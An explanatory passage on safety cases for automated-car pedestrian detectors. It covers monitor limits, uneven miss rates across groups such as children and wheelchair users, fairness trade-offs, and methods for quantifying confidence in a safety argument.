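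Engineers have to choose which differences from the training images make a frame count as new, because almost no frame matches a training image exactly. A monitor that measures overall similarity may rate a woman pushing a bicycle as very familiar, since the training data contain thousands of women and thousands of bicycles, and rate a harmless new billboard as less familiar.

Test results for monitors depend on this choice. Researchers often train a network on one public data set and count how many images from another the monitor flags. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs for networks trained on animals and vehicles. Good results on such a test are weak evidence that a monitor would flag a hoverboard, because telling a house number from a horse is a much easier problem.

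Burton and Herd also question whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to monitor. A network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, and engineers often cannot establish why it made a particular error. If most of a pedestrian detector's misses involve ordinary pedestrians in poor light, even a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs would prevent few of them.

They recommend dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images, and experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they cause errors. They also suggest changing the definition, by restricting the environment or requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not. Engineers can also avoid some of the circularity by making a narrower claim, such as "The monitor flags 95% of frames in which fog hides a pedestrian beyond 40 metres." People can create and measure these conditions,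 so a reviewer can check the claim without first defining the distribution of all street scenes. Such claims don't cover conditions nobody has named, so for those the safety case has to rely on simpler guards, low speed and reports from cars in service.

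## Bias: failures that fall unevenly

A safety case has to make claims about named groups of people as well as named conditions such as fog, because a detector can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often for one group. Suppose that 5% of a car's encounters are with wheelchair users, whom the detector misses 4% of the time, and that it misses everyone else 0.4% of the time. The overall miss rate is

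0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.58%

This detector would meet an overall limit of 1% on misses, although it misses wheelchair users ten times as often as it misses other people. Wheelchair users account for 5% of the encounters and about a third of the misses.

### Testing a small group

A random test of 1,000 encounters would include about 50 wheelchair users. A detector that misses 4% of wheelchair users would still have a 13% chance of finding all 50. If it did, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that its miss rate for wheelchair users is below about 5.8%.

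Showing that the miss rate for wheelchair users is below 1% takes about 300 encounters with them and no misses, by the 3/p rule. Random collection would need about 6,000 encounters to include that many. For a group that makes up 0.25% of encounters, such as wheelchair users at dusk, it would need 120,000. Staged trials with volunteers are a far cheaper source of evidence, provided that they resemble real encounters.

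Engineers who search the results for badly served groups can find differences that are due to chance. If they compare 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look different even if the detector works equally well for all of them. They should repeat the test for those groups on fresh data before they change the design.

### Several meanings of "bias"

People use "bias" for several problems that need different remedies, so a safety case should specify which one it means.

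| Problem | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too simple for its task | A model that assumes people are taller than they are wide misses crouching children, however many it trains on | A more flexible model |
| The data are unrepresentative | The training images contain almost no wheelchair users | More images of wheelchair users |
| The labels are wrong more often for some cases | Annotators overlook people in dark clothes at night | Label checks for each condition |
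| A sensor works less well for some people | A camera records little contrast between dark clothes and a dark road | A different sensor |
| Harm falls unfairly | People who live on the cars' main route bear most of the risk | A decision about who may bear how much risk |

Harm can fall unevenly even if the detector works equally well for everyone. If it misses people in one of every 10,000 encounters, whatever their group, someone who crosses the cars' route ten times a day faces ten times the risk of someone who crosses once. An 80-year-old is also more likely than a 30-year-old to die in a collision at the same speed. Conversely, a model that overestimates everybody's height by 10 cm is biased in the statistical sense but may harm nobody.

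### Sensors and labels in medicine

Pulse oximeters work less well for some people. They shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and skin pigment affects the reading. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A model that relies on these readings will tend to underestimate how ill some Black patients are.

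In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software was biased against Black patients because it was trained on the wrong label. Its developers wanted to predict who would need care, but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Partly because Black patients have poorer access to care, less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so cost understates their needs.

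The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Choosing equally ill patients from both groups would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against the cost labels would have revealed little wrong.

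### Children, skin tone and darkness

The best-known recent study of pedestrian detectors changed one of its main findings between versions. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four public data sets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's apparent age group and gender. One data set already had skin-tone labels. The revised version, published later, is titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table gives averages over the eight detectors.

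| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Gap between children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Gap between skin tones | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

The age gap hardly changed, but the skin-tone gap almost disappeared. In the first version, nearly all of the skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people but only 8.08% and 10.76% of light-skinned people, respectively. The gap for the other six detectors averaged about 0.2 percentage points. In the published results for dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed slightly fewer dark-skinned people than light-skinned people.

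Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had earlier reported, in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, that detectors did worse on pedestrians with skin types 4 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). By contrast, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that a newer model, YOLO11, detected people with darker skin more reliably than people with lighter skin in general photographs. For the related task of face detection, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that dark-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage, but disagreeing about whether women or men are.

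These results do not support a general claim about skin tone in either direction, so a manufacturer has to test its own detector with its own camera.

The evidence about children is much stronger, since every detector in the study missed them more often than adults. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to size, because children fill fewer pixels and detectors often miss small objects. The labelled images contained only 591 children and 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance affected the result, they removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap stayed about the same. That was to be expected, because removing adults at random from a test set does not change the share of them that a detector misses on average. The check does not show whether more children in the *training* data would help.

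Both versions of the paper report larger gaps at night than by day. In the first, the detectors missed women and men about equally often by day, but missed women 3.5 percentage points more often at night. The age gap grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night, although the night-time figure is based on only about 70 children.

These rates are all for research models on single images, so they are not the rates at which cars on the road fail to detect people. The labelled pedestrians were also relatively easy to see, because the researchers left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden.

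The size of a gap can also be a poor guide to safety. In the published version's check on imbalance, the Faster R-CNN detector missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. PRNet's gap was smaller, at 17 points, but it missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children. A safety case should therefore limit the miss rate for each group as well as the difference between groups.

### Pose and hidden legs

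Some groups that matter for safety are not demographic. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They worked out each pedestrian's pose automatically from existing annotations of joint positions and facing direction.

At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. Someone crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. People with straight legs close together, who are often standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with bent or spread legs.

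Hidden legs had a larger effect. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of view, the miss rate rose by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for part of the head. A person with a hidden ankle often has hidden knees too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one joint. Parked cars hide pedestrians' legs in this way. The gaps persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain them.

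The threshold affects these gaps as well as the overall miss rate. For one model, YOLOv12-X, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the gap between leg positions from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Engineers who change the threshold therefore have to repeat the tests for each group.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps between poses. For age, however, Li and colleagues found that the two most accurate detectors had larger gaps than all four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. Improving a detector overall may therefore help some groups less than others.

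### Bias after detection

A car can detect two people equally well and still treat them differently. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They used another model to describe photographs of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed mentions of gender and discarded unsuitable descriptions, which left 3,157. They then added details such as gender or disability, kept the rest of each description the same, and asked each tested model whether the car should stop.

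Qwen-3, a small open-weight model, stopped in 92% of scenes when the text did not mention gender, but in only 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. It stopped in about 10% of scenes when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of scenes with pedestrians described as paralysed, and in at least 99.6% for every other disability category. The differences for GPT-4o were much smaller, around half a percentage point where they were significant.

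Most of these models are small, and none was driving a car, so the percentages are poor evidence about any vehicle in service. But the experiment shows that testing the detector alone is not enough. If a later component receives information about who the pedestrian is, engineers also need to test its decisions for each group.

### Bias in the safety argument

Engineers can address bias at several points in the argument, starting with the requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a detector that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A detector that finds 99% of adults and 80% of children could look acceptable under this requirement if few children use the crossing. An invented version with separate limits might read:

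- Claim: in each of eight named groups, the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 1% of encounters.
- Evidence: for each group, results from at least 300 independent encounters without a miss.
- Assumption: the encounters within each group resemble those in service, and the labels assign people to the right groups.

The next step is the data. AMLAS, the method that the SMIRK team followed, requires developers to set requirements for four properties, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a detector for British road signs:

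- Relevance: the data represent the environment and equipment in which the system will work. The team in the example has images from Germany, so it removes those with signs not used in Britain.
- Completeness: the data cover all the relevant conditions for every class. The example requires images for each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.
- Balance: each class has enough examples. The example requires equal numbers of every sign.
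- Accuracy: errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within set limits. The team trains its annotators and checks a random sample of their work.

Completeness is the most demanding of the four. The example has three or four levels for each condition, which makes 1,728 combinations before the team removes those that cannot occur. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

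Balance between classes does not guarantee balance within them. A data set can have as many pedestrians as cars and still contain no wheelchair users. The requirements would include wheelchair users only if somebody listed mobility aids as a condition to cover. In the example, signs warning of particular wild animals are rare in the data, so the team merges them into one class, which makes the class sizes equal. But the merged class could pass its test even if the detector misses nearly every sign for one species.

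A random check of labels, like an average miss rate, can hide a high error rate in a small group. If annotators make errors on 1% of adults and 10% of wheelchair users, a sample of 200 labels may contain only a handful of wheelchair users, and probably no errors among them. Annotators can also disagree about who belongs to a group, so a reviewer should ask how they assigned people to groups.

Finally, manufacturers may want to claim that errors are not concentrated anywhere. Engineers support this by testing on slices, which are subsets of the test set such as children at dusk or people behind parked cars. But they can examine only the slices they define, and Foygel Barber's result about conformal prediction implies that no method can guarantee a low error rate for every possible group without making prediction sets much larger. Manufacturers can defend the narrower claim that errors are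 not concentrated in any group the safety case names, provided the safety case explains how the engineers chose those groups.

### Balanced data and realistic data

A dataset with equal numbers from every group helps engineers learn about small groups, but does not reflect how often each group appears on the road. In testing, engineers can largely resolve this conflict by weighting the results. Suppose they test 1,000 encounters with wheelchair users and 1,000 with other people, and measure the miss rates given at the start of this section. The plain average is 2.2%, far too high an estimate for the road. Weighting the results by each group's share of encounters on the road, 5% and 95%, gives the correct 0.58%, and the engineers also have a useful estimate for each group.

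Paterson and colleagues say that the data for final verification need not be balanced or complete. They expect these data to over-represent realistic but difficult cases, such as obscured signs in fog and poor light. This is sensible for finding faults, but the percentage of failures in the tests is not the failure rate in service unless engineers weight the cases by how often they occur in service.

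Weights cannot correct for unrealistic encounters within a group. If engineers film every wheelchair user in daylight in a flat car park, 1,000 such encounters provide little evidence about a wheelchair user at a kerb in the rain.

Balancing the training data has a side effect on scores. Suppose half of the training patches show a pedestrian, but only 5% do on the road. If nothing else differs, engineers can correct the scores by adjusting the odds, which are the chance of a pedestrian divided by the chance of none:

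odds on the road = odds from the model × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.5 / 0.5)

A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 5% chance of a pedestrian, and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. Without this correction, a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms would be wrong.

### When equal calibration rules out equal error rates

Fairness can also mean several things that are impossible to achieve together. A hospital might want a positive result to be equally reliable for two groups of patients, and its model to make errors equally often in both. The table shows what happens if the illness is more common in one group.

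| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged by the model | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged by the model | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ill patients missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of ill patients. But healthy people in group A are four times as likely to get a false alarm. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from the arithmetic:

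false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that is ill), v is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and m is the miss rate. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never detects an ill patient.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of ill patients and y that of healthy ones. Then

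p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

With x = 0.8, y has to be 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Two groups with different base rates can share x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly.

The theorem does not prevent a detector from having equal miss rates for children and adults. Everyone in both groups is a pedestrian, and a false alarm usually involves nobody, which is why Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not assign false alarms to groups. The theorem does apply to places, because pedestrians are more common in some, such as outside a school, than in others, such as on a quiet road. If an imperfect detector's scores are calibrated in both places, at least one of two averages must differ between them: the average score for pedestrians or the average score for everything else. Engineers have to decide which property matters most. For braking, it is usually a low miss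 rate in each place, with a limit on false alarms.

### Can lower total risk justify higher risk for some?

Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in some region, five of them wheelchair users, and automated cars would kill 50, eight of them wheelchair users. Total pedestrian deaths would halve, but deaths of wheelchair users would rise by 60%.

The argument for allowing the cars is that 50 more people would die each year without them. In a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared many possible futures and found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Waiting might also harm wheelchair users in the long run, if the cars become better for them through experience on the road.

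Opponents object that the total doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Wheelchair users would face more danger so that others could face less, without having agreed to it, and many of them might never ride in the cars. A German government ethics commission addressed both concerns in 2017. It held that automated driving needs a positive balance of risks, but also that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The second rule concerns unavoidable accidents in which software might choose between victims, which is different from a detector failing to detect someone. But a manufacturer that has measured the higher miss rate for wheelchair users and launches the car anyway has decided who bears the risk.

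Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York proposed in 2023 that an ethics assurance case should address this question openly. Such a case has the same structure as a safety case, but its top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. The argument is built from four principles: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Under the principle of justice, its writers have to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Fewer deaths overall would support the claim about doing good but would not be enough to establish the claim about justice.

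The example is an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre, where passengers receive much of the benefit while pedestrians and cyclists share the risk. The method requires the writers of the safety case to state who benefits and who is exposed to the risk, which a single risk figure does not show. But it does not determine how much extra risk for one group is equitable, so people who accept the same principles can still disagree about the eight wheelchair users.

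A manufacturer could adopt a stricter rule that no named group may be worse off than it is with human drivers. In the example, this rule would prevent three additional deaths among wheelchair users by blocking a system that saves 50 lives a year. That is hard to defend if those are the only options, but they rarely are. Engineers can often reduce the risk to the group directly, with lower speeds, another sensor or different routes, and the ALARP principle already requires such measures where they are reasonably practicable. The total number of deaths should decide whether the system is deployed only after the manufacturer has shown that it has taken every such measure.

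Either rule needs a human baseline for each group, and human drivers do not treat everyone equally. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. So far, crash data are a poor source for such comparisons. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles include only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, which is too few to tell whether its cars are as safe for children as for adults.

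## Weighing the uncertainty of the argument itself

Safety cases often contain accurate results, such as a count of very few crashes, that do not fully support the claims based on them. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. Some engineers list the reasons for doubt and answer each in words, while others try to calculate how much confidence remains.

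### The claims of a complete argument

Burton and Herd set out the argument for a component trained by supervised learning, drawing on earlier work that included the AMLAS method, which the SMIRK team followed. The top claim is that the component fulfils its safety contract often enough, and five further claims support it. The table roughly matches each of the five to the AMLAS stages that supply most of its evidence.

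| Claim about | What has to be true | Typical evidence | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements are complete, and the model's limits are clear enough for the rest of the car to compensate | Lists of known triggering conditions, safety analysis | 1. Scoping; 2. Requirements |
| Data | The data suit the task and the labels are accurate | Coverage analysis, label checks | 3. Data management |
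| Design | This kind of model, with its monitors, can meet the requirements | Benchmarks on similar tasks, tests on the car's computer | 4. Model learning |
| Performance | The trained model meets each requirement | Tests on separate data, mathematical proof | 5. Verification |
| Operation | Engineers find and deal with new weaknesses during use | Monitoring, fallbacks, update procedures | 6. Deployment |

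In the scoping stage, the team identifies which of the car's safety requirements the detector has to meet. It then turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness. In the data management stage, the team produces separate data for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. The developers train candidate models and record why they chose one. People who did not build that model then test it on data the developers have not seen. Finally, engineers install the model in the car and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements. At each stage the team also writes one part of the safety argument, and it may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

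Two smaller claims are easy to overlook. Developers often remove parts of a network or use less precise numbers to fit it on the car's computer, so the design claim needs evidence that the model works as well there as it did in the laboratory. The operation claim needs evidence that an update that fixes one weakness does not make another unacceptably worse.

Burton and Herd consider testing against the requirements essential, but doubt that it can give enough confidence alone. For some properties, engineers can add a mathematical proof. For example, a program may be able to prove that changing the pixels of a given image by less than a certain amount never alters the detector's answer. The proof covers every such change, which testing cannot do, but it applies only to the images that engineers chose to check. Proof methods also scale poorly to large networks.

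### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed separating the safety argument from the argument for believing it. Their safety argument contains only the claims, context and evidence that explain why the system is safe. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to trust these. Engineers mark the points in the safety argument where a reader might have doubts, and attach a piece of the confidence argument to each. Doubts can concern context, evidence or inference, as in these examples for a pedestrian detector:

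| Type | Statement in the safety case | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The car meets only the kinds of road user listed in the specification | Electric scooters have become common since the team wrote the list |
| Evidence | The detector found 39,800 of 40,000 pedestrians in the test images | Some labels are wrong |
| Inference | A detector that meets its limit on missed frames is safe enough | Misses may recur on the same person |

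At each marked point, the engineers must give reasons to believe the statement, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why these are too small to matter. For the labels, they might report that a second team rechecked a random sample, state the error rate it found, and show that the detector would meet its target even if every wrong label hid a missed detection.

Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument keeps the safety argument short enough to read and lets a reviewer see exactly which statements lack support. But the confidence argument also consists of claims and evidence, so a reviewer can doubt the second team's labels as easily as the first team's. Somebody has to decide when to stop adding support, which is easier if engineers know which doubts more data would reduce and which it would not.

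### Four levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd take a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. A detector's miss rate can illustrate its first four levels:

1. Chance variation. If a detector misses exactly 0.5% of pedestrians, it will miss five in 1,000 encounters on average, but often three or seven. Engineers can calculate this spread.
2. The rate itself. Engineers do not know the true rate, but if they observe five misses in 1,000 independent encounters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. More encounters would narrow it.
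3. The completeness of the evidence. All 1,000 encounters may have taken place in dry weather. Engineers can judge how much this matters, but the confidence interval does not include it.
4. The structure of the problem. Engineers may not know which conditions affect the detector at all, or which kinds of road user exist. They can perhaps rank one explanation above another, but they have no basis for a probability.

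Probabilities cannot measure uncertainty at the upper levels because they divide a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. Dow writes that "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty" before a probability can be measured. Someone who rolls a die a thousand times can estimate the chance of a six, but the rolls provide no information about a different die that someone may substitute tomorrow. Similarly, measuring errors on pedestrians at crossings could not have revealed to Uber that its developers had left out jaywalkers.

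Burton and Herd use a second scale, taken from Bradley and Drechsler, for the amount of uncertainty within each level. Uncertainty is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, severe if there is enough only for a partial one, and classed as ignorance if there is too little for any. They say an argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so even a very narrow confidence interval cannot make up for ignorance of what the test left out.

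Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. An automated car in a busy city is close to this last case. Waymo's mileage has since provided strong evidence about injuries, but it came from cars already on public roads, so it does not show that manufacturers can make a convincing argument before launch.

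### A worked example in subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, is one way to calculate with incomplete evidence. It replaces a single probability with an opinion that has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If r observations support a claim and s contradict it, the formulas are

belief b = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)

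uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The number 2 is a conventional weight for starting without evidence. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. The expected value of the claim is b + u/2, which divides the uncertainty equally between success and failure. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) uses such opinions to combine a test result with doubts about the test.

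Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its detector has a recall of at least 98%, meaning that it finds at least 98% of pedestrians. In 40,000 independent tests, it finds 39,800 and misses 200, a recall of 99.5%. The resulting opinion has belief b = 39,800 / 40,002 = 0.99495, disbelief d = 0.00500 and uncertainty u = 0.00005.

The engineers then consider three doubts. They recheck 1,000 labels and find 997 correct, which gives a belief in the labels of 997 / 1,002 = 0.99501. The image supplier states that the images represent 99.5% of the situations the car will meet. The engineers take this as a belief of 0.995 and leave the other 0.005 as uncertainty. They have only the supplier's word for this figure, and they choose to set their trust in the supplier at 0.995 too.

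The operation for weakening one opinion by doubts about its source is called trust discounting. If t is the belief in the source, then

new belief = t × b

new disbelief = t × d

new uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)

The engineers apply this once for each doubt.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
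| With doubt about labels | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| With doubt about representativeness | 0.98504 | 0.00495 | 0.01001 | 99.00% | 97.2% |
| With doubt about the supplier | 0.98011 | 0.00493 | 0.01496 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The last column is calculated from the Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, with parameters 2b/u + 1 and 2d/u + 1. Expected recall stays above the 98% target, but the lower end of the interval falls below it in the third row. A million more tests would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty in the last row comes from the labels, the images and the supplier. The engineers would do better to check for themselves how well the images represent the road.

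That advice is sound, but the lower limit of 96.3% deserves less trust. The curve behind it is the one that about 132 tests would produce, so three doubts of half a per cent each have cancelled almost all the weight of 40,000 results. A worst-case calculation gives a different answer. At a combined confidence of 95%, the miss rate is at most about 0.57% and the share of wrong labels at most about 0.87%. If every wrong label conceals a miss, and the detector always fails in situations that the images do not represent, recall is still at least

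0.995 × (1 − 0.0057 − 0.0087) ≈ 98.1%

The detector therefore passes under one method and fails under the other. The worst-case calculation leaves out the doubt about the supplier because the 99.5% for representativeness is a share of situations, whereas trust in the supplier is the probability that this share is correct. If the supplier is wrong, the true share might be 70%, and multiplying by 0.995 does not describe that possibility well.

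### Results for real traffic signs

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises German traffic signs. They assumed a car that drives itself on the motorway and must return control to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign is dangerous. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. They formed an opinion from these counts, discounted it for imperfect calibration, and concluded that a cautious engineer should assume a recall of no more than 94%.

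Some of this caution comes from the calculation. For the recall counts alone, they report a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%, but their formulas give those limits for a 99% interval and about 96.2% to 98.9% for a 95% interval. It is also unclear why poor calibration should reduce confidence in recall. A badly calibrated model may well miss more signs, but the count of ten misses already includes them.

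The most useful part of the experiment concerns data coverage, the share of relevant combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, that appear in the data. Herd and Burton varied coverage instead of measuring it. The lower limit on recall was about 91% with 99% coverage and about 70% with 90% coverage. The outcome therefore depends heavily on coverage, which engineers can measure only against a list of conditions they wrote themselves.

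### When an assumption fails

If the safety contract assumes a clean camera lens, it requires nothing of the detector once the lens is dirty. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, therefore divide the argument into a sufficiency claim, that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, that it stays safe if they do not. With ordinary probabilities, the two combine as

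P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe | A) + P(not A) × P(safe | not A)

where A means that the assumptions hold. Herd and colleagues replace each probability with an opinion, so that a confident guess and a well-tested figure do not count equally.

In an invented example, the lens is clean on 98% of journeys. The car completes 99% of journeys with a clean lens safely, and 60% of those with a dirty one. Overall, it completes 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 98.2%, of journeys safely. If engineers halve the failures with a clean lens, this rises to 98.7%. If they instead add a sensor that detects dirt and stops the car, so that 95% of journeys with a dirty lens end safely, it rises to 98.9%. The sensor helps more, even though the lens is dirty on only 2% of journeys.

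### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Other researchers had proposed ways to calculate confidence long before this. One method uses a Bayesian network, in which engineers draw a node for each claim or source of doubt and specify how probable each claim is for every combination of states of the nodes it depends on. Herd and Burton describe a version by Denney and colleagues, who linked the network to the diagram of the safety case and gave each source of doubt five possible states, from very low to very high confidence.

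Dempster–Shafer theory, on which subjective logic builds, allows engineers to leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a test was sound, and 99% sure that a claim is true if the test was sound. A Bayesian network also needs the probability that the claim is true if the test was not sound. With a guess of 50%, confidence in the claim is 94.1%, and with a guess of 20% it is 91.1%. Under Dempster–Shafer theory, the engineers can avoid this guess by assigning 0.891 to belief and 0.009 to disbelief, and leaving 0.1 uncommitted. The probability of the claim then lies between 89.1% and 99.1%.

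The wider range more accurately reflects what the engineers know, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether the car may drive. A Bayesian network handles shared causes better. If one supplier collected both the training and the test images, a single mistake could undermine two pieces of evidence. Engineers can represent that shared cause as one node with arrows to both. If they discounted each piece separately, they would treat the doubts as independent.

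The original rule for combining evidence in Dempster–Shafer theory can give strange results when sources conflict. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The rule discards every combination on which the doctors disagree. Only the tumour is left, so the result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Jøsang replies that the rule is correct for combining firm constraints and that people had applied it to the wrong situation. Subjective logic therefore offers several rules, and the engineer has to choose the one that fits the situation.

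### Do the numbers mean anything?

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Most used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. The proposals were usually supported by a worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway changed details of these examples and found that every method could also produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

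Combining confidence figures into a single number can mislead. In a hypothetical safety case covering ten hazards, the engineers are 99% confident that they have controlled nine but have no evidence about the tenth, so they score it as zero. Averaging the ten figures gives 89%, which looks acceptable even though the tenth hazard alone could kill somebody. Multiplying them gives zero, which is a better warning, but the product also falls as the argument is divided into more claims. For 100 well-supported, independent claims at 99% each, it is only 37%, and an engineer could raise it by merging claims without collecting any new evidence.

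Defenders of calculation can answer, as Jøsang did, that a bad result may come from the wrong formula. Averaging the ten hazards is wrong, for example, because all of them must be under control. Engineers can also use the figures only for comparison, such as finding which doubt matters most, as in the example with 40,000 tests. Reviewers who refuse to calculate still have to decide whether many small doubts add up to a large one, and they can make the same mistakes in their heads, where nobody can check them.

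These answers justify using calculation to aid judgement, but they do not establish that claims with a calculated confidence of 98% are true 98% of the time. To test that, researchers would need many past safety cases and a record of which claims proved false. Such a record is hard to compile because serious failures are rare and varied. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their method still needs this kind of empirical check. Until someone carries it out, a manufacturer should not use a calculated confidence as an acceptance criterion.

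In a simpler, three-valued scheme, engineers call a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge to support it, and otherwise call it uncertain. If a claim depends on ten others, and nine are true but one is uncertain, the claim is uncertain too, so the good results cannot hide the gap. The drawback is that almost every claim about a learned detector may end up uncertain, and then the scheme no longer distinguishes good arguments from poor ones.

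### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In 2013 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, proposed building confidence by eliminating defeaters, an approach called eliminative argumentation. For the claim that a detector finds pedestrians reliably enough, a reviewer might raise these:

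- Against the claim: the detector misses people who push bicycles.
- Against the evidence: annotators used the same mistaken instructions for the training and test images.
- Against the inference: the tests count missed frames, but the danger comes from several misses in a row.

The engineers answer each defeater with evidence or a change to the system, and confidence grows as they eliminate more of them. If they eliminate three of five, they record a score of 3/5. As Herd and Burton point out, this does not mean 60% confidence. One of the two remaining defeaters could be fatal to the claim, and an engineer could turn 3/5 into 8/10 by splitting the three eliminated defeaters into eight. The list of open defeaters is much more useful than the score.

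Bloomfield and Rushby adopt defeaters in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing assurance cases. They want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the claim must be true if the statements supporting it are. This forces engineers to state missing conditions. For example, "the detector passed the test, so it is reliable" needs the further claim that the test conditions resembled those on the road. The argument is ready when the engineers know of no unresolved defeater that could change the decision. They keep answered defeaters in the document so that later reviewers can check the answers. Small doubts may remain, but the engineers have to argue that they are negligible both individually and together.

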